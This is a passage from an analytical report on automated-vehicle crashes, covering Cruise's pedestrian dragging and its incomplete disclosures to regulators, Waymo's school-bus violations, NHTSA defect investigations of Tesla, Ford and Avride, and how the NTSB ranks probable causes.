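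After a collision, the response of Cruise's software depended partly on which side of the taxi had made contact, which it determined from the tracked position of the object just before impact. The lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact. It therefore directed the taxi to pull over in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

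The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. Two separate errors led to the dragging, and correcting either would probably have kept the taxi still.

At this stage, it made no difference how Cruise's software had classified the object, because the software treated anything the taxi hit, other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object, as a vulnerable person. After hitting something the software treated as a person, the taxi paused for only about a twentieth of a second before driving off.

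The software could have used several signals to recognize what was happening. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. One wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. The software eventually stopped the taxi because it treated the difference in wheel speeds as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

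The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman warns that the name is too strong, since the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He suspects that Cruise favoured moving its taxis out of traffic because it had drawn heavy criticism when stranded ones blocked streets.

That criticism was reasonable. Hundreds of Waymo taxis later stalled during a San Francisco blackout and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. But collisions are much rarer than situations the software can't handle, so requiring a car to wait for a human check after hitting something would block few streets.

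Cruise's remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, could have made this check. They connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could hear the bumps. By then the taxi was already pulling over without waiting for their advice. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

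### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Cruise's staff learned of the dragging gradually. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi had stopped, and took more than 100 photographs and videos. The remote staff had seen the taxi move. But Cruise first rated the crash as minor, apparently because remote assistance had described it that way, and took two hours to raise the rating to the highest level. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the taxi's data, more than four hours later.

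At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity posted the news in a chat channel with 77 colleagues. Senior leaders had discussed it by 7 a.m. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew before the first meetings with officials that day.

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed | Was the dragging discussed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
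| NHTSA | Full video, which kept cutting out; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, with connection problems; the DMV disputes this | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, without problems | Yes |
| Reporters | A clip that left out the dragging | No |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and to answer any questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff prepared for a question about the taxi's second movement, which a deputy general counsel considered the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes. Nobody from Cruise raised the subject, and NHTSA never asked about it, because the video kept failing and the presenter stopped it after the impact in at least one showing.

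The written reports were worse, because an internet fault cannot explain what they left out. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first two reports largely to a paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first. Koopman notes that the same deputy general counsel approved a draft of the first report that omitted the dragging. In the second report, a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It described the dragging only in the third report, in early November, after GM had pressed for it.

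Cruise went beyond staying silent with the press and gave reporters a false account. Early news stories had blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, and executives understandably wanted to correct them. But well into the afternoon of 3 October, staff were still telling reporters that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", though senior communications staff knew by then that it had not.

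The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the taxi's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which the DMV had learned of from another agency. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

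### What a company's own inquiry can establish

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise set out to mislead its regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The best support for its conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the whole video within hours and showed it to city officials, who could be expected to talk to the DMV. But one interviewee remembered a participant in the DMV meeting saying, "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask", and another recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

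These facts are consistent with Cruise being willing to reveal the dragging but not wanting to raise it first. That is less serious than concealment, but it left regulators to find the most important fact in the case themselves. Dan Luu argues in *cruise report*, a commentary on the inquiry, that such conduct is normal at technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most of the large ones. If he is right, companies that build safety-critical machines with ordinary software-industry habits are likely to repeat this conduct.

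The inquiry's great strength was its access to Cruise's records and staff. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, and Cruise waived legal privilege over many of its in-house lawyers' messages. Few outsiders would have obtained the chat logs so quickly. Readers can use them to check who knew about the dragging and, almost to the minute, when they knew.

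Quinn Emanuel's lawyers did not interview the regulators, so they heard only one side of the dispute over what Cruise had shown. Cruise's security staff ran a forensic check of the presenter's computer, but it could not settle the question. One employee at the DMV meeting agreed with the regulators that Cruise had not played the full video. The lawyers also did not interview the two remote assistance workers who had described the crash to Cruise. They learned of these workers only after the layoffs, when one declined an interview and the other did not reply.

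Exponent relied on data and explanations from Cruise and wrote that it could not guarantee their accuracy. The redactions cover most of Exponent's account of how the software perceived the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, the part another developer would most want to read. Neither firm assessed whether Cruise's operations were safe in general. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the most favourable light possible, since the company wanted to win back its regulators' trust.

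The finding on intent deserves particular caution because Cruise's lawyers wrote it while the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating the company, and before authorities imposed penalties. The technical findings that embarrass Cruise, such as the map error, are easier to believe because the company had no reason to invent them.

### A child in Santa Monica

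A Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March, is the fullest official account but gives no probable cause. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger and was driving at 17 mph past a queue of five cars. The girl got out of the last car and ran across the road through the gap in front of that car. The taxi braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

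Unlike Cruise's taxi, Waymo's stayed where it was. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the taxi to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

Waymo said the taxi detected the girl immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The NTSB's account does not give an impact speed. In a blog post that January, Waymo also claimed, based on its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

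The comparison is plausible. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², the gap between 14 and 6 mph corresponds to braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the taxi, and many people would be slower than that. But the comparison appears to assume that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. Some drivers would have gone more slowly past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

If Waymo's figures are right, a car braking equally hard over the same distance would have stopped completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, only 1 mph below the taxi's speed. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. At 15 mph, the taxi would probably not have hit her. NHTSA opened its own evaluation five days after the crash.

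### School buses and a fix that did not hold

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children on an undivided road. The Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo taxis, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Claims Journal reported that in one Austin case, the taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

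NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software fault that could make them slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. It told the agency it had finished installing the fix on 17 November. Shepardson reported that Waymo had refused the school district's request to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was solved.

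At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also preliminary, reports that the taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

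The taxi's first response was correct, and it would have complied with the law if it had waited. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent replied, and another followed the taxi past it. Shepardson's report suggests that the passing traffic prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. Its account also does not explain what the agent could see, or why one mistaken answer was enough to let the taxi proceed.

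On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as identifying "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. The public version of the filing omits the total.

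Without the total, it is difficult to judge how much the fix helped. Waymo finished installing it about three months into the 2025 school year, and roughly nine months of term followed before NHTSA opened the query. If the reports cover that whole period and the rate did not change, about three-quarters of them would date from after the fix, and a growing fleet would raise that share. A majority of reports dating from after the fix is therefore compatible with some improvement, although it shows that the fix did not achieve a recall's purpose of removing the problem.

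*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has not received a school-bus citation since March 2026. This may reflect a real improvement in the spring, but a taxi receives a citation only if someone catches the violation, and the chance of that varies by city. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas the Atlanta reports relied on people who happened to see a violation. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

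School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses about 39.3 million times a year. But Koopman estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure, that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He argues that a person who broke this law dozens of times would probably lose their licence, whereas Waymo's software, which is in effect the same driver in every taxi, faced no visible consequence from state regulators. He suggests a points system that could take a fleet off the road, or bar it from driving in certain conditions, after repeated violations.

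### The worker in another state

Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo's safety chief told a Senate hearing that the company uses it when a car cannot determine how to handle a situation. Misplaced reliance can still occur, even though remote assistance seems to solve the problem of the inattentive driver by requiring a person's attention only when the car requests it. In the Tesla crashes, drivers trusted software that had not detected a hazard, whereas in Austin the software stopped for the hazard and then relied on mistaken input from a remote worker.

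A remote worker also has less information than someone in the driver's seat, who has been watching the street and can look around. The worker joins partway through a scene and sees only what the cameras send. Connection delay makes this worse when the car is moving, since at 25 mph it travels 11 metres in a second. Delay should matter less for a taxi that has already stopped, so it is unlikely to explain the answer in Austin on its own.

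A more likely problem is that remote staff may come to expect a bus's signals to be off if that is true of nearly all the buses they see, though nobody has yet shown that this played a part. In the experiments on road scenes described earlier, viewers missed more than half of the hazards when hazards were rare. A company could guard against this by requiring a second opinion before a car passes a bus, or by having the car stay put whenever its own cameras still detect a stop arm. Both would cause some delay, but an extra minute's wait at a bus is minor compared with the risk to a child.

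It is unclear how common such errors are, because the companies do not publish how often cars ask for help or how often the answers are wrong. Senator Edward Markey, a member of the Senate's commerce committee, asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro about remote assistance. According to School Bus Fleet's summary of his 2026 report, all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Markey found that only Waymo used workers overseas, and that a substantial share of its remote staff had no US driving licence. Delays varied widely between companies, and each set its own limit for what counted as unsafe.

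A licence would not have guaranteed the right answer in Austin, since the agent was in Michigan and the question required no driving skill, only knowledge of what an active school bus looks like. A worker from a country without such buses would have to be taught that. The missing intervention rates are a bigger gap, because a system that needs one answer every few thousand miles is different from one that needs an answer on every trip, even if both companies call their cars driverless. Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate further and is drafting legislation on remote operators.

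## Defect investigations that pool many crashes

A single crash is weak evidence of a defect, because a drunk driver, a badly parked truck or bad luck might explain it. NHTSA therefore looks for patterns across similar crashes. Its Office of Defects Investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves on to an engineering analysis if its concerns remain. After a recall, it can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. It opened one for Waymo's taxis in November 2026.

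### What 956 Tesla crashes had in common

NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, began with crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working. It became an engineering analysis in June 2022 and closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at impact or shortly before.

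Investigators reviewed 956 Tesla crashes. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, they studied onboard video, event data recorders and logs. The other 510 came from reports that Tesla filed over the following year. For those, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. They then set aside about half of the 956 crashes.

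| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Counted in the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 | Yes |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 | Yes |
| Driver apparently cancelled the automatic steering by accident | 111 | 0 | Yes |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 | No |
| Too little data | 131 | 4 | No |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 | No |
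| Test version of Full Self-Driving in use | 75 | 1 | No |
| Other | 37 | 0 | No |

In 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. The time was at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and less than 2 seconds in 8. It was therefore 5 seconds or more in 59 crashes, or 54%. On the assumptions used earlier for single crashes, a driver at 70 mph needs about 3.7 seconds to react and stop, so the drivers in those 59 crashes would have had enough time at ordinary highway speeds.

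*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA's closing summary, states that an attentive driver would have had adequate time to avoid the collision or make it less severe in all 211 frontal crashes. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because NHTSA had no measurements for 102 of the crashes, and because a driver at 70 mph who has two seconds to avoid an obstacle and takes 1.5 of them to react still hits it at more than 60 mph.

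In 135 crashes with usable data, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered equally late. These percentages are high partly because the data cover only crashes, and drivers who brake in time usually avoid one. Inattentive drivers also cause many collisions without any automation, and NHTSA gives no equivalent figures for manual driving.

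The better evidence against the design is that these drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks on their engagement. Fortune (2022) reported that, at an earlier stage of the investigation, NHTSA found that many drivers had their hands on the wheel as Tesla required but took no action to avoid the crash. Where video existed, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds. NHTSA found the same pattern across all Tesla models and hardware versions, which makes it much harder to attribute to individual carelessness than a single crash would be.

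The accidental cancellations reveal a design problem that would be easy to miss in a single crash. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. The group that NHTSA studied in detail included 55 of these crashes, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

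Crash data alone could not show that Tesla's design was worse than anyone else's, so NHTSA also tested competitors' cars. Their systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed automatically, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its steering off, which can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to engage and had few limits on where it worked. In its view, this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

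### The recall and whether it worked

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot. It conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with larger warnings and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The update also made the attention checks stricter just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and near traffic controls off the highway. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the cars had the update by the end of 2025.

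Almost every car therefore received the remedy, but NHTSA doubted that it was adequate and opened a recall query when it closed the investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla of 6 May, lists 20 crashes in updated cars: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental cancellations. When the cabin camera was obscured, NHTSA's testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The fix for accidental cancellations was an optional setting. Owners of existing cars had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving.

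The twenty crashes after the recall occurred in less than five months, a rate of about four a month, compared with about 17 a month in the same three categories between August 2022 and August 2023. The lower rate may not be an improvement, because the later count was preliminary and covered only cars that already had the update. NHTSA also did not know how far those cars had travelled on Autopilot. It asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which it needed to tell whether driving had become safer or there had been less of it.

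### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

In most of the measured frontal crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for several seconds. Sun glare, fog and dust can impair the driver's view as well as the car's, so an early warning matters more. NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD) in these conditions in October 2024, after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents.

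FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

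A system with only cameras has difficulty recognising poor visibility because it has to estimate from a poor image how much the image is missing. A washed-out picture of an empty road can look much like a washed-out picture of a road with a car on it. Radar could sometimes detect the car, although it has trouble with stationary vehicles.

Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started work on an update the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also said publicly that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras, and NHTSA has since asked for the test results.

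In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA closely connects the system's perception with drivers' expectations. It wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asked what Tesla had done to reduce false alarms and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards.

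The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asked whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system had. The agency has not found that any of them misled drivers, but they are relevant because a driver who believes that FSD can handle fog has little reason to take over when fog appears.

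NHTSA also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer that question and seven others. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The investigation was still open at the start of December 2026.

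Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars are too few to show whether the same cars would have done better with radar. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, which the agency thinks could have caused under-reporting.

### BlueCruise and Avride

In April 2024, reports of the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes prompted NHTSA to open a defect investigation into Ford's BlueCruise. NHTSA upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering 129,222 vehicles, according to MarkLines' *U.S. NHTSA upgrades probe of 129,222 Ford vehicles over BlueCruise use*. By then NHTSA had counted 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of events without a crash, using information from Ford, owners' complaints and mandatory crash reports. These totals include incidents involving comparable Ford vehicles outside the investigation. In 2025,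 NHTSA told Ford that it knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones.

Four collisions are not enough for the kind of statistics NHTSA compiled on Autopilot, so the case depends more on how Ford designed the system. TFLcar's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Ford’s BlueCruise System* reports that, according to NHTSA, Ford's cruise control ignores stationary objects above 62 mph. Ford gave the NTSB a slightly higher threshold of 65 mph. *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes Ford as calling BlueCruise "a convenience feature designed in accordance with industry standards".

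Avride, a start-up that offers driverless-taxi rides in Dallas, had a much smaller fleet. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 200 of its vehicles. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes them as changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid objects in the road. Insurance Journal's *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026) quotes the agency as writing of "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride said that its incidents per mile were steadily falling.

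The agency had identified 16 crashes, one with a minor injury. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in all of them, according to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents. Crash reports cannot show how many other crashes the monitors prevented.

Avride reported a defect on 19 August and recalled 223 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* lists the number of incidents as 21 and includes the company's statement that its software "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This differs from the Tempe crash, in which Uber's software kept changing its classification of what it had detected. A rule that makes a car wait until its software is certain does not protect against errors made with high confidence.

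Avride's recall came 15 weeks after the investigation opened, whereas Tesla's came 18 months after NHTSA upgraded the Autopilot case. One likely reason for the difference is that companies must report even minor crashes involving an ADS, so a pattern can emerge quickly in a small fleet. An operator can also update its own vehicles without persuading owners to change a setting.

### Why crash counts differ between makers

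NHTSA gets many of these cases from crash reports required by Standing General Order 2021-01, which it issued under its power to demand reports from any person "by general or special order". Companies must report a qualifying crash regardless of who caused it, so a report is not evidence that the system failed. NHTSA took 510 crashes from these reports for the Autopilot investigation but counted only 216 of them in its findings.

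The number of reports also depends heavily on how a company learns about crashes. In its BlueCruise report, the NTSB counted 2,439 reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of all Level 2 reports. Ford filed 35, and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten each. More than half of new cars from the major manufacturers have Level 2 systems, so differences in use seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

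Tesla's cars send data to the company after many crashes, and 83% of its reports came from that data. The NTSB's figures imply that the share for all other makers together was about a quarter. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. The Philadelphia car had called 911 automatically, but Ford had not designed the data it received from the car to show whether BlueCruise was on.

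The NTSB concluded that Ford lacked a mechanism for learning of the crashes it had to report. If two makers' cars each had 1,000 reportable crashes, and one maker learned of 80% of them while the other learned of 5%, the first would report 800 and the second 50. The more diligent company would look 16 times worse even though the cars were equally safe.

Tesla's own count of crashes is also incomplete. NHTSA found that the company receives data mainly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The car also needs a phone signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed, some of them severe. NHTSA said its Autopilot analysis did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and other makers.

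Mileage is the other missing figure. The standing order does not require it, so NHTSA has had to ask Tesla for it separately in each investigation. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That is about five times Tesla's monthly average up to the end of 2025, but without mileage no one can tell how much of the rise comes from greater use. Total mileage would not be enough either, because there are fewer crashes per mile on highways than in cities. Ford says that drivers have covered more than 500 million miles with BlueCruise, but the company hears of so few crashes that this figure cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

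In the NHTSA presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) gives descriptive statistics and states that "no safety claims are being made".

Outsiders have less information, because companies can redact details from the public version of a report. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash that killed a member of a Pennsylvania school board. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had the same problem a month later.

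Avride has disclosed more than Tesla. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces an Avride report with only the date and place names masked, and it shows that the other vehicle, a pickup truck, had run a red light. Similar detail from Tesla would let outsiders separate crashes like this one from those in which the car failed to react, without revealing much about Tesla's software.

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB called for a standard record of what an automated system was doing before a crash, and for makers to report crashes and mileage. NHTSA planned to consider adding such data to event recorders but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed its old recommendations, judging that they had been handled unacceptably, and replaced them with two new ones. One would require Level 2 cars to notify their maker of reportable crashes, and the other would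 require recorders to store whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and any faults. Both are sensible, but neither covers mileage, so regulators could receive a complete list of crashes and still be unable to calculate a crash rate.

### Patterns and mechanisms

Pooled reports rarely show why the software missed something. The Philadelphia crash would have appeared in NHTSA's Autopilot table as another frontal collision with a driver who reacted late. Investigators had to study that one car closely to learn that its driver monitoring could miss a raised phone, and they needed Uber's full record of the Tempe crash to discover that the software had lost its tracking history. An agency that knows of such a mechanism can look for it in other crashes, but is unlikely to find it by sorting hundreds of brief narratives.

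An investigator who studies one missed obstacle sees only the harm from not braking. Large numbers of complaints can also show the harm from braking too often, which carmakers give as their reason for limiting how readily their cars brake. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead, and closed the case in 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". The agency did not rule out a defect, but its finding is some evidence that carmakers could accept more false alarms than they do now. That may not hold for harder braking or heavier traffic.

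## How safety investigators divide the cause

The NTSB ends each crash investigation with a short statement of the probable cause and, ranked below it, the contributing factors. Readers have to infer the difference from the cases. The human-factors writer Marc Green points out in *Death By Uber 4* that the board did not formally define "probable cause" in its Tempe report.

The table covers eight crashes in date order. The last column lists who received new recommendations.

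| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors | Recommendations to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck driver did not yield; Tesla driver was inattentive through overreliance | Autopilot's design, which permitted long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | Department of Transportation, NHTSA, six carmakers, two trade associations |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Truck driver backed into an alley and expected a driverless shuttle to stop far enough away | Shuttle attendant was not in a position to take manual control | None |
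| Culver City, January 2018 | Tesla driver did not respond, through inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design permitted this; driver went against Tesla's guidance | None | None |
| Tempe, March 2018 | Operator did not monitor the road and the system because of her phone | Uber's risk assessment, oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; impaired pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk; Arizona's weak oversight | NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle administrators, Uber |
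| Mountain View, March 2018 | Autopilot steered into the gore because of its limitations; driver did not respond, through distraction and overreliance | Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring; for the severity of the injuries, a damaged barrier that two California agencies had not dealt with | NHTSA, the federal workplace safety agency, SAE International, nine makers of portable devices |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Truck driver did not yield; Tesla driver was inattentive through overreliance | Autopilot's design; Tesla's failure to limit where it worked; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits | None listed in the NTSB's summary |
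| San Antonio, 2024 | Ford driver did not respond, through distraction and overreliance | Ford's system could not detect and respond to the stopped car; the stopped car's position, possibly due to its driver's impairment | Department of Transportation, NHTSA, Ford |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Ford driver did not respond, through alcohol, distraction, overreliance and misuse | Driver's speed; Ford's poor integration of speed control | Same as San Antonio (joint report) |

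Every probable cause includes something a person at the scene did or failed to do. A carmaker's system is part of the probable cause in only two crashes, Culver City and Mountain View. Regulators appear only among the contributing factors, in the Tempe and Delray Beach crashes.

### A truck and a shuttle in Las Vegas

The Las Vegas crash was much milder than the others, and the automated vehicle seems to have done what its designers intended. On 8 November 2017, a shuttle built by the French company Navya was carrying seven passengers and an attendant around a 0.6-mile loop downtown. It had no steering wheel or pedals. Its operator, the transit company Keolis, had opened it to the public for the first time that day.

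The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* cites Navya's incident report, which the board checked against video. From 45 metres away, the shuttle detected a delivery truck backing towards an alley and tracked it continuously. It began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres from the truck, the distance its programmers had set for any obstacle. Eleven seconds later, the truck's front tyre hit the shuttle, but nobody was hurt.

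The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming and knew it was automated. He assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away, then looked to the other side because of a pedestrian in the alley. The board included both his expectation and his decision to back into the alley in the probable cause. This was the only one of the eight crashes in which the person who misjudged the automation was outside the automated vehicle. He may have expected the shuttle to leave him as much room as a human driver would.

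The attendant pressed the emergency stop, waved and struck the window with his palm. To sound the horn or move the shuttle, he needed a hand-held controller, which was in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. The board named "the attendant's not being in a position to take manual control" as the contributing factor. This wording presents a storage practice as a fact about the attendant, and it would have been more accurate to name the company, Keolis. Keolis had told NHTSA that its attendants would be in a position to take control if needed, but its policy was that manual mode was not for emergencies. After the crash, it required attendants to keep the controller available throughout each trip.

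### Similar facts at different ranks

The NTSB has treated the same feature of Autopilot as a contributing factor in some crashes and as part of the probable cause in another. For the Williston crash, it listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design permitted the driver's prolonged disengagement. Two years later, in the Culver City brief, it included the design in the probable cause for almost the same reason. For the Delray Beach crash, it again listed the design as a contributing factor.

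Williston and Delray Beach each involved a truck driver who had failed to give way, whereas nobody outside the Tesla was an obvious candidate for blame in Culver City. But the board had already named two people in the probable cause for Williston and could have added the design. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, criticized the system for giving the driver "far too much leeway" to divert his attention, according to Good Morning America.

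The NTSB's findings on the two Ford crashes are also hard to reconcile. The board found that both crashes were probably beyond the abilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems, but it listed the failure to detect and respond to the stopped car only in San Antonio. Speed may explain the difference. The San Antonio driver was about 5 mph over the limit. In Philadelphia, the board found that the systems would have been more likely to help at the 45 mph limit, so it listed the driver's speeding and Ford's speed control instead. This emphasis is reasonable, but the car's failure to detect the Elantra in time was still a cause, because a car that detected it early enough could have braked even with a drunk and speeding driver.

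Ford's driver monitoring does not appear in either statement, although its weaknesses led to two of the report's six new recommendations. For the Mountain View crash, the NTSB had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. The board did not explain the omission, but perhaps it was less sure that better monitoring would have prevented the Ford crashes.

In Tempe, the statement of cause does not directly mention the software's failure to recognise the pedestrian, which the board covered only under Uber's poor risk assessment. When Sumwalt opened the board's meeting, however, he called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", namely Uber's safety culture, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture* (2019). The board then put the operator's actions in the probable cause and Uber's safety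 culture among the contributing factors.

### What rule could explain the ranking?

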